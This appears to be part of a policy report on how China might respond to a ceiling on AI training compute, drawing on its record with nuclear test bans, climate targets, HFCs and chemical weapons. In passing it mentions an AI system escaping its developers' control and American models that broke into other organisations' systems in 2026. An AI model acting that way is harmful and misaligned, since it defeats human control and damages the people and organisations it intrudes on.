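The extra allowance made the freeze more generous than it sounds. A developing country that used 100 units of HFCs a year in 2020–2022 and had an HCFC baseline of 60 units would have a ceiling of 100 plus 65 per cent of 60, or 139 units, which is 39 per cent more than it used before. Governments also signed before the baseline years had begun. Chinese producers spent 2020 to 2022 in a price war, partly because higher output in those years would earn them larger quotas later.

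China accepted the amendment in June 2021, more than a year before the United States ratified it, and began to issue production quotas in 2024. China usually insists that it is a developing country, but here it agreed to a timetable between those of the rich countries and the most lenient group, which includes India.

### How much catching up was enough?

| | When China resisted | What it accepted later | When it accepted |
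|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | 1963: no bomb | Signature of a full test ban | 1996: a working arsenal, after about 45 tests |
| Nuclear arsenals | 2020: about 300 warheads, against 6,000 American ones (including retired) | No limit so far | – |
| Greenhouse gases | 2009: largest emitter, but a third of US emissions per person | Self-set cut of 7–10% from the peak by 2035 | 2025: emissions at or near their peak |
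| HFCs | 2009: largest producer, with fast-growing use | Freeze in 2024, 80% cut by 2045 | 2016: years of permitted growth still to come |

The record roughly fits the usual summary that China rejects limits while it is behind and accepts them once it has caught up, except that China didn't need to match the leader. When it signed the test ban in 1996, the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests to China's 45 or so and had many times as many warheads, but China had a deterrent that it considered good enough. In the two environmental cases, China was already ahead in total quantity, and its acceptance depended on whether the limit left room for the growth it expected.

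A better summary is that China accepts a ceiling when it already has enough for its own purposes, or when the ceiling is comfortably above what it expects to need. This also fits its nuclear arsenal, which it is still expanding and still refuses to cap. How many warheads are enough depends on how many could survive an American attack and get past American missile defences, so improvements in American weapons or defences can raise the number.

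Beijing objected to the Partial Test Ban Treaty in 1963, although its rules were the same for every country. The treaty would have held back a country that had yet to test a nuclear weapon much more than the three nuclear powers that negotiated it, and Beijing judged it by that effect. China found the Kigali deal on HFCs acceptable because its rules were unequal, requiring rich countries to start cutting five years before China's freeze.

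### Could something else explain the record?

How much China had to give up explains a good deal of its climate record. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries, and by 2025 these were cheap enough that cutting emissions no longer looked like a straightforward sacrifice. For HFCs, rich countries pay into a fund that covers part of developing countries' costs. The same explanation works poorly for the nuclear test ban. China signed it even though it probably had to give up more than the United States, which had far more test data for computer simulations of its warheads.

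Technical readiness is harder to separate from catching up. China's nuclear tests of 1994–1996 probably helped it finish a generation of smaller warheads, which could count as either readiness or having enough. HFCs are the more useful case, because China agreed to cut them while foreign companies still held key patents on the replacements. When it signed, it only had to believe that it would be ready before the cuts began.

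Outside pressure helps to explain the timing in 1996. In 1995, Japan had suspended most of its grant aid to China over its nuclear tests, and countries without nuclear weapons had agreed to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, on the understanding that a test ban would soon follow. Wrecking the test ban treaty would have hurt China diplomatically, and without that pressure it might well have gone on testing for a few more years. But intense pressure in 1963 and at Copenhagen did not get China to accept a limit, and neither has US pressure over arsenals since at least 2020. China set its 2035 climate goal without pressure from Washington, since the Trump administration was withdrawing from the Paris climate agreement. Pressure seems to have led China to accept a limit sooner when it was nearly ready to do so, and to have achieved little otherwise.

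China's record on chemical weapons suggests that Beijing doesn't simply dislike inspectors. China joined the Chemical Weapons Convention when it took effect in 1997, and the State Council Information Office counts 701 international inspections in China by the end of 2024, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites. The office says no other member has received more.

The chemical weapons ban is also a partial exception to the pattern. Russia declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and the United States nearly 28,000, while China declared no stockpile of its own. China was far behind and accepted the limit without trying to catch up. But that limit was zero, which removed the leaders' advantage, whereas a higher ceiling can preserve it.

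### From four cases to a forecast

These four cases are a small sample, and they aren't independent. Two concern nuclear weapons, and officials who work on a new treaty know what their predecessors said about the last one. The cases are well-known disputes in which China resisted first, not a random selection, so they leave out limits that it accepted quietly. The chemical weapons ban shows that adding even one more case can change the overall pattern. The decisions also span six decades and very different leaders, from Mao, whose government rejected the 1963 treaty, to Xi, whose government made the climate pledge.

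The record is more useful for predicting what Beijing will ask for than whether it will sign. Beijing's demands have been fairly consistent: the leading countries should cut first or cut more, baselines should come late, and China should have time to grow before any limit takes effect. Chinese negotiators would very likely ask for at least some of this in talks about compute.

Their answer is harder to predict, partly because it isn't clear how far behind China is. Hu Xijin's estimate of three to six months would suggest that China is close to having enough. But Epoch AI traced only 5 or 6 per cent of the world's frontier AI chips to China. By that measure, China's position looks more like the one it had in warheads in 2020, when it refused to negotiate.

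Nobody knows how much compute is enough, either. A government can decide to stop at a few hundred nuclear warheads that can survive an attack, because they will deter an enemy with thousands. But a country that stopped adding compute could keep falling further behind in science, business and military power for as long as its rival continued. A ceiling that bound both countries would address part of this fear, though each would still want to be sure that it already had enough compute.

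Another difficulty is that China has been slow to accept limits. It took 33 years to go from denouncing one test ban to signing another, 16 years to go from Copenhagen to an absolute emissions target, and seven years to go from the first HFC proposals to the Kigali Amendment. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two. If Beijing takes as long as it has before to accept a ceiling on computing power, the systems the ceiling was meant to prevent will already exist.

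AI also differs from these cases in that a system that escaped its developers' control in Hangzhou could harm China first. A Chinese nuclear test posed little danger to the government that ordered it, and the damage from China's emissions is spread over the whole world and many decades. If the leadership came to believe that such harm from AI was likely, it would have a much stronger reason than it had in 1963 or 2009 to accept a limit before catching up.

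## How would China receive a compute ceiling set at current levels?

The Chinese government hasn't published a position on a compute ceiling, so any answer is an inference from what it has said and done on related subjects. Its reaction would depend largely on the ceiling's design, because a limit "at current levels" could hold China where it is, let it catch up, or at first stop only the United States.

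### A worked example

This example uses invented round numbers. The United States has 100 units of compute and China has 20. The largest American training run so far used 10 units for three months, and the largest Chinese run used 2 units for the same time. Four designs would affect the two countries very differently:

- A national freeze holds the United States at 100 and China at 20, so the ratio stays at 5 to 1.
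- An equal national limit of 100 stops the United States at once, but China may keep growing. If China doubles its stock every year, it has 40 units after one year and 80 after two, and it draws level after about 2.3 years.
- A common ceiling on single training runs forbids any run larger than 10 units for three months. American developers are already at that size, so the limit stops them first. A Chinese developer could still train a model with five times as much compute as any Chinese model so far, though it would need half the country's chips for three months.
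- A catch-up schedule holds the United States at 100 while China adds 10 units a year for six years, until it has 80. In return, Washington promises to allow the chip sales that this requires.

The common ceiling would not reduce the American lead in total compute. With 100 units of compute, American developers could carry out ten maximum-size runs at once, while Chinese developers could carry out only two. American developers could also run five times as many copies of a finished model, which would be a large advantage if AI systems do much of the research on their successors.

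The gap is probably wider than 5 to 1. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power, while Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent, a ratio of about 14 to 1. At that ratio, China would need to double its computing power every year for nearly four years to reach an equal national limit. The estimate excludes smuggled chips and any computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling comes close to the millions of chips needed to narrow the gap significantly.

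Most of these chips probably aren't used in the race to build the largest models. Epoch AI finds that leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic use only part of the world's AI compute. A ceiling on training runs wouldn't affect the rest, but a national freeze would apply to all of it, including the chips that run a bank's chatbot or a hospital's scanner. China has little spare compute to help it adapt to such a freeze. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes Justin Lin of Alibaba as saying that daily demand already takes up "the vast majority of our compute". If the total couldn't grow, most of the chips for a larger training run would have to be diverted from serving existing customers.

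### Which design would count as equal?

"Equal rights" can mean the same rules for all countries, no obstruction by others, or a real chance to catch up. The four designs differ greatly in how well they meet each of these standards.

| Design | Same rules | No obstruction | Real chance to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| National freeze | Only in wording | No | No |
| Equal national limit | Yes | Only if chip controls go | For China, if it can get chips; little help to poor countries |
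| Common ceiling on training runs | Yes | Mostly | In the size of models, not in total compute |
| Catch-up schedule | No | Yes, if exporters keep their promise | Yes, up to the agreed level |

The national freeze would give each country a different allowance, and Beijing would certainly point this out, though a defender could say that the same ban on adding compute applies to everybody. Beijing might also compare compute per person, as it did with emissions. In the example, the United States would keep about 20 times as much compute per person as China.

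A freeze would also be awkward to start, because each government would have to declare what it owns. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Beijing would have to either admit to having any smuggled chips or accept a ceiling below the computing power it actually has.

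An equal national limit is easy to defend publicly, and China would have little reason to object to it on principle. The United States would be much more likely to refuse, since it could not add computing power while its main rival increased its own fivefold. For a country with 200 chips, an allowance of 100 units would be useless without the money to use it.

The common ceiling satisfies the demand for equal rules and lets China catch up in the size of its models. It also requires less of Washington than an equal national limit does, because American companies could keep building data centres. Of the four designs, it is the one both governments could most plausibly sign.

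The catch-up schedule sets different rules for different countries to make the result fairer. China has accepted this before, in the agreement on refrigerant gases, which gave it a later timetable than rich countries. But its negotiators would probably resist stopping at 80. They would also have to explain to poorer countries why China deserved a faster schedule than they did, or why it needed special treatment at all.

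### How chip controls could undo an equal limit

China can double its compute every year only if it can make or buy the chips. If American export controls stay in place and its stock grows by 25 per cent a year instead, China would take more than seven years to go from 20 units to the equal national limit of 100. Although the agreement would allow both countries the same amount, only the United States would have that much at the start.

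Chinese factories can't yet make up the difference. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory chips, that share could fall to around 1 per cent by 2028. The shortage is already slowing development. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent has delayed its next model and that Alibaba expects slower growth in its cloud business until 2028.

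Chip controls would do much less to distort a common ceiling on training runs. Reaching 10²⁷ operations within a year takes about 60,000 H100s, equal to only about 5 per cent of the frontier chips that Epoch AI has traced to Chinese owners. Many of those chips are slower than an H100 and they aren't all in one place, but a determined government could assemble enough of them. China could therefore reach that ceiling even under the present controls, though it would still have fewer chips for everything else.

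### Would Beijing reject it as containment?

Chris McGuire argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will refuse any limit on its AI capabilities while it thinks it can catch up. McGuire led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council after working on arms control with Russia. He put China eight months behind the United States, a gap Beijing believes it can close. A government in that position worries more about falling further behind than about what a terrorist might do with a dangerous model.

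McGuire expects Beijing to treat a limit as arms control, which it distrusts. Leading Chinese military strategists have described arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Chinese leaders also have no experience comparable to the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the memory of which pushed American and Soviet negotiators towards an agreement.

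The 2024 talks in Geneva fit this account. According to McGuire, the United States sent technical experts to discuss shared risks, while China sent diplomats who complained about export controls.

Chinese commentary suggests that the suspicion would survive a change of American policy. In September 2026, some American politicians argued against any moratorium on AI just as company heads were calling for a slowdown. Chinese experts told the Global Times that both camps wanted to contain China (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that the last three American administrations have all assumed that China is their most important competitor in AI.

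The argument also has a commercial version. In June 2026, three days after filing confidentially to go public, Anthropic called for a coordinated pause. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, concludes that a pause would raise barriers for newcomers and so prolong Anthropic's advantage. A government that took this view would expect a compute ceiling to protect whoever is ahead when it takes effect.

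Chinese advisers were still making the case for development at a forum in Hong Kong on 2 December, according to *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research* (Faisal, 2026). Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" and that China shouldn't restrict it because of "one concern or another". Gong Ke, who heads a state-backed institute on AI strategy, wanted evidence and market forces to set the pace, rather than a few chief executives.

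The best reply is that this argument assumes a limit that would stop China from catching up. A freeze at each country's current level would do that, but a common ceiling would stop American developers first and leave Chinese ones room to grow. McGuire draws a different conclusion from Geneva, but his account also suggests that diplomats who keep raising export controls may be telling the other side what China would want in return for an agreement.

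The speakers in Hong Kong were also open to some restrictions. Gao would allow them on systems that can exceed their original design or change their own objectives, and Gong compared AI to civil aviation, where companies must meet strict safety requirements. They were answering American executives who wanted a slower pace, and no one had offered them a treaty with equal terms. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), Scott Singer says Beijing's hostile response in September probably reflected geopolitics rather than a permanent position. He thinks Beijing may change its position if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

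### Would it accept on conditions?

The Communist Party has a selfish reason to want a limit. The Center for American Progress's *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that the Party's core interest is to stay in power, and that an out-of-control AI system could cause enough chaos to threaten its rule. The Party probably believes it can manage Chinese developers, but it can't manage OpenAI or Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. An international agreement is one of the few ways for Beijing to gain a say over what American companies train.

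Beijing may also have indicated its price. On 30 August 2026 Yuyuantantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, published conditions for AI talks with Washington. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) notes that officials often use this account to signal policy, though it ranks as state media and can't commit the government. It had two main conditions:

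- All the participants must jointly draw a line between genuine security threats and "mere technological competition".
- Before any substantive talks, the United States must prove that its own companies face the same rules on safety, disclosure and audits.

The Center for American Progress considers the second condition less demanding than it sounds. Washington had already held back some American models, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced ones from January 2028. The first condition is harder to meet because it depends on where the limit is set. Still, China wants to help set that limit, so it has not ruled one out.

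Senior Chinese officials have expressed related concerns for years, and MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects many of their statements. In 2023, Ambassador Zhang told the Security Council that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang warned against "reckless competition" in AI and offered to discuss robust rules under the UN. In July 2026, Xi called for better measures against loss of control because AI was advancing so fast.

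Some scholars who distrust Amodei's motives, including Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, also want an agreement on safety. In May, Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* (2026) called safety one of the few areas where cooperation was still possible and urgently needed. At the Hong Kong forum, Xue Lan, also of Tsinghua, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would exceed the limits they had set for it. That is a good argument for regulating compute, which developers can measure before they start training.

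However, none of the statements that MIRI collected endorses a limit on compute. A government can call for rules, or for a stop button, without accepting any limit on training. MIRI, where Scher and colleagues drafted their treaty, wants a compute limit and chose statements that would encourage others who want one. China has also long attached conditions to nuclear disarmament that nobody expects the other side to meet.

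The August conditions have had one small test. Three weeks later, the two sides discussed AI in New York, although Washington had not publicly proved anything about its companies. Either the demand for proof was negotiable, which would be encouraging for a negotiator, or Beijing didn't regard those talks as substantive, which would mean that serious talks had yet to begin.

Even people who favour talks expect modest results for now. In China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, says arms control is not yet a suitable framework because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests technical exchanges that wouldn't immediately require binding restraints on both sides. China therefore seems more likely to accept a ceiling with conditions several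 years from now, or in the months after a serious accident, than in the next round of talks.

### Could China quietly welcome a limit?

A ceiling might suit China because it would slow the leader. In the invented example, suppose that without a ceiling American compute doubles every year while China's grows by half. After three years the United States would have 800 units and China about 68, so the ratio would have gone from 5 to 1 to almost 12 to 1. Even a national freeze would leave China in a better relative position than that.

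Epoch AI finds that five large American companies raised their share of the world's AI compute from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025, and that China's share has fallen. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

McGuire expects China to refuse a ceiling today, but he accepts that this logic would apply if the gap were wider. If Beijing saw the American lead growing quickly and felt threatened, he thinks it would probably welcome talks that put even modest limits on American AI. This is part of why he wants tighter export controls, which he believes could extend the lead to 18 or 24 months.

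China may also care less than the United States about having the largest model. Kyle Chan of Brookings told a US House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers and companies were concentrating on efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines. Scott Alexander, in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, describes a "fast follow" strategy in which China would spend about ten years catching up in chip production, accepting weaker models in the meantime while trying to win in applications. A country with that strategy would lose relatively little from a common ceiling on training runs, and the ceiling would make it harder for its rival to get further ahead.

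But China, as a follower, also depends on American progress. Chinese developers learn from American models, sometimes by distilling them, and would learn less if those models stopped improving. The ten-year plan also conflicts with a long national freeze. A three-year freeze might protect China while it is weak, but a twenty-year freeze would prevent it from using the chips it hopes to make in the 2030s.

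A more serious objection is that China can benefit from an American slowdown without signing an agreement. According to Faisal, Amodei and Altman both disclosed in November that their companies had slowed some internal work, and Anthropic had delayed a large training run by at least six weeks. China didn't have to admit any inspectors in return. It would have a reason to sign only if it doubted that voluntary restraint would last, or if the United States offered something else, such as chips.

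The gap in models may also be too small for this forecast. According to China Daily, Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only about 3 per cent behind American ones on benchmark scores in October, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. That figure probably understates the gap, since scores bunch together once models can answer most of a test's questions. But if Chinese developers really are close, a common ceiling at current levels would bind them only a few months after it bound the Americans. In return for that brief advantage, they would give up a chance to take the lead.

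If China privately welcomed the ceiling, outsiders would find it hard to tell. Chinese officials wouldn't want to admit that their country needed its rival to slow down, so they would probably complain about hegemony and ask for conditions, much as they would if they were reluctant. The best clue would be what they argued about, since a delegation that haggles over the size of the largest permitted training run is closer to accepting a limit than one that debates whether there should be a limit.

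### Are the principles only bargaining language?

Beijing's principles require a lot of other countries and rather little of China, so it is reasonable to suspect that they are mostly for bargaining. Beijing has been flexible about them when they became inconvenient, as with its own extraterritorial rules on rare earths and the unequal timetables for refrigerants.

Xi has made promises to developing countries in person, and 38 countries have joined an organisation built around those promises. If China agreed to freeze each country's computing power at its current level, it would be asking countries such as Indonesia and Ethiopia to stay far behind permanently. American diplomats could then quote Xi's warning about "historical injustice" against him, after years of criticism from Beijing over US chip controls.

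Losing support among WAICO members would hurt China, but it probably wouldn't stop China from accepting a ceiling. Most members want Chinese training, models and investment, and a country that left in protest would lose access to some of these without changing the agreement. China could also limit the damage by negotiating an exemption for countries with little compute. A government that believed its own survival was at stake would accept the remaining loss of support.

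The principles are therefore a better guide to what kind of agreement China could sign than to whether it would sign one. They count heavily against a permanent national freeze but hardly at all against a common ceiling on training runs. A short freeze would be the most revealing case, because China's principles would count against it while its interests would favor it. If China's share of compute kept falling and Beijing still refused to consider a three-year freeze, that would be fairly good evidence that its commitment to equality is sincere, though it could also mean that Beijing didn't trust the freeze to end.

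### What would Beijing probably ask for?

Beijing has not stated its terms for a compute ceiling, so all the demands discussed here are inferences. The safest inferences are the demands that Chinese officials already make in other talks.

#### Chip controls

China would almost certainly demand relief from American export controls in return for accepting a ceiling. The September talks on AI were part of a trade round that, according to Global Times, also covered tariffs, and officials who discuss AI and trade at the same meeting can easily exchange concessions on one for concessions on the other. McGuire wants Washington to keep export controls out of any AI dialogue, which would probably leave Beijing with no reason to accept a ceiling.

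How much relief from US export controls would be enough is a more speculative question. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that the controls are aimed at advanced AI, not semiconductors. A common ceiling would reduce Washington's need for them, because no country could use extra chips to train a larger model than the ceiling allows. As a compromise, the United States could sell chips only to data centres that inspectors monitor, which would give Beijing more compute while letting Washington know where the chips were.

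China would probably refuse any limit on its own chip production. It is trying to build nearly all of the chip supply chain at home, and eWeek mentions reports that officials urged some companies to pause purchases of Nvidia's H200 and use domestic chips instead. Beijing wants to be able to buy American chips without depending on them. A treaty that allowed imports but capped Chinese production would keep China dependent on American chips.

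#### UN standing

Beijing would want the UN, its preferred channel for AI governance, to have some role in an agreement, but negotiations need not start there. The most likely sequence, though this is a guess, is a private deal with Washington followed by a General Assembly resolution that invites other countries to join. That way, China would avoid months of negotiation among nearly 200 governments and could still present the result as multilateral.

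Beijing would be much less willing to join a body that the United States and its allies had designed. The Yuyuantantian post accused Washington of trying to make its own safety boundaries the default rules for the world. China would therefore care about having an equal part in setting the threshold, as well as about the number itself.

#### Inspections

Any inspections would have to be reciprocal, given the demand that American companies submit to the same audits. China's experience with chemical weapons inspectors shows that it can accept foreign inspectors at civilian sites. Chinese negotiators would probably prefer inspectors who count chips and measure electricity use to ones who read code or copy model weights, because inspectors who see less pose less risk of spying.

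Military computing would be the hardest part to agree on. The Fudan centre points out that the US Defense Department agreed in May 2026 to put eight companies' AI on classified networks, which makes AI development harder to check from outside. China might ask for access to military computing sites, knowing that Washington would refuse, or both governments might prefer to exempt them. An exemption would be easier to agree on, but it would weaken the ceiling unless the parties also limited how many chips could go there.

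McGuire thinks no agreement limiting China's AI could be verified, and he expects China to cheat. That is too pessimistic about very large training runs, which are hard to hide because they need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of power. His case is stronger against a national freeze, because small hidden clusters would add up.

#### Developing countries

China would very likely ask for exemptions or later deadlines for countries with little compute, because of its promises to the Global South. It would probably also ask for a fund or training for them. The exemptions and delays would make little practical difference, since few of those countries could approach a high ceiling.

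China might claim the same treatment for itself, depending on how the ceiling is designed. It would have little need to under a common ceiling, which would already leave it room to grow. If the United States proposed limits on each country's total computing power, China would probably ask for terms between those for rich and poor countries, with more time to comply than the United States but less than a poor country such as Togo.

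#### Uses other than frontier training

Beijing would try to confine the ceiling to training the most advanced models. Ordinary use already takes up most of Chinese developers' compute, and the government wants AI in factories, schools and hospitals. A limit on those uses would hurt the economic growth that the leadership has promised. The comments from Hong Kong suggest the same preference, since Gao wanted restrictions aimed at particular risky systems.

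Training and use are hard to separate. Developers now improve a model partly by having it attempt millions of tasks and training it on the successful attempts. Most of the computing in that process looks like ordinary use. If the agreement didn't count it, a company could stay under the ceiling and still make its model more capable. The United States would want to count this computing, while China would worry that a definition of training broad enough to do so could also cover a factory adapting a model to its own machines.
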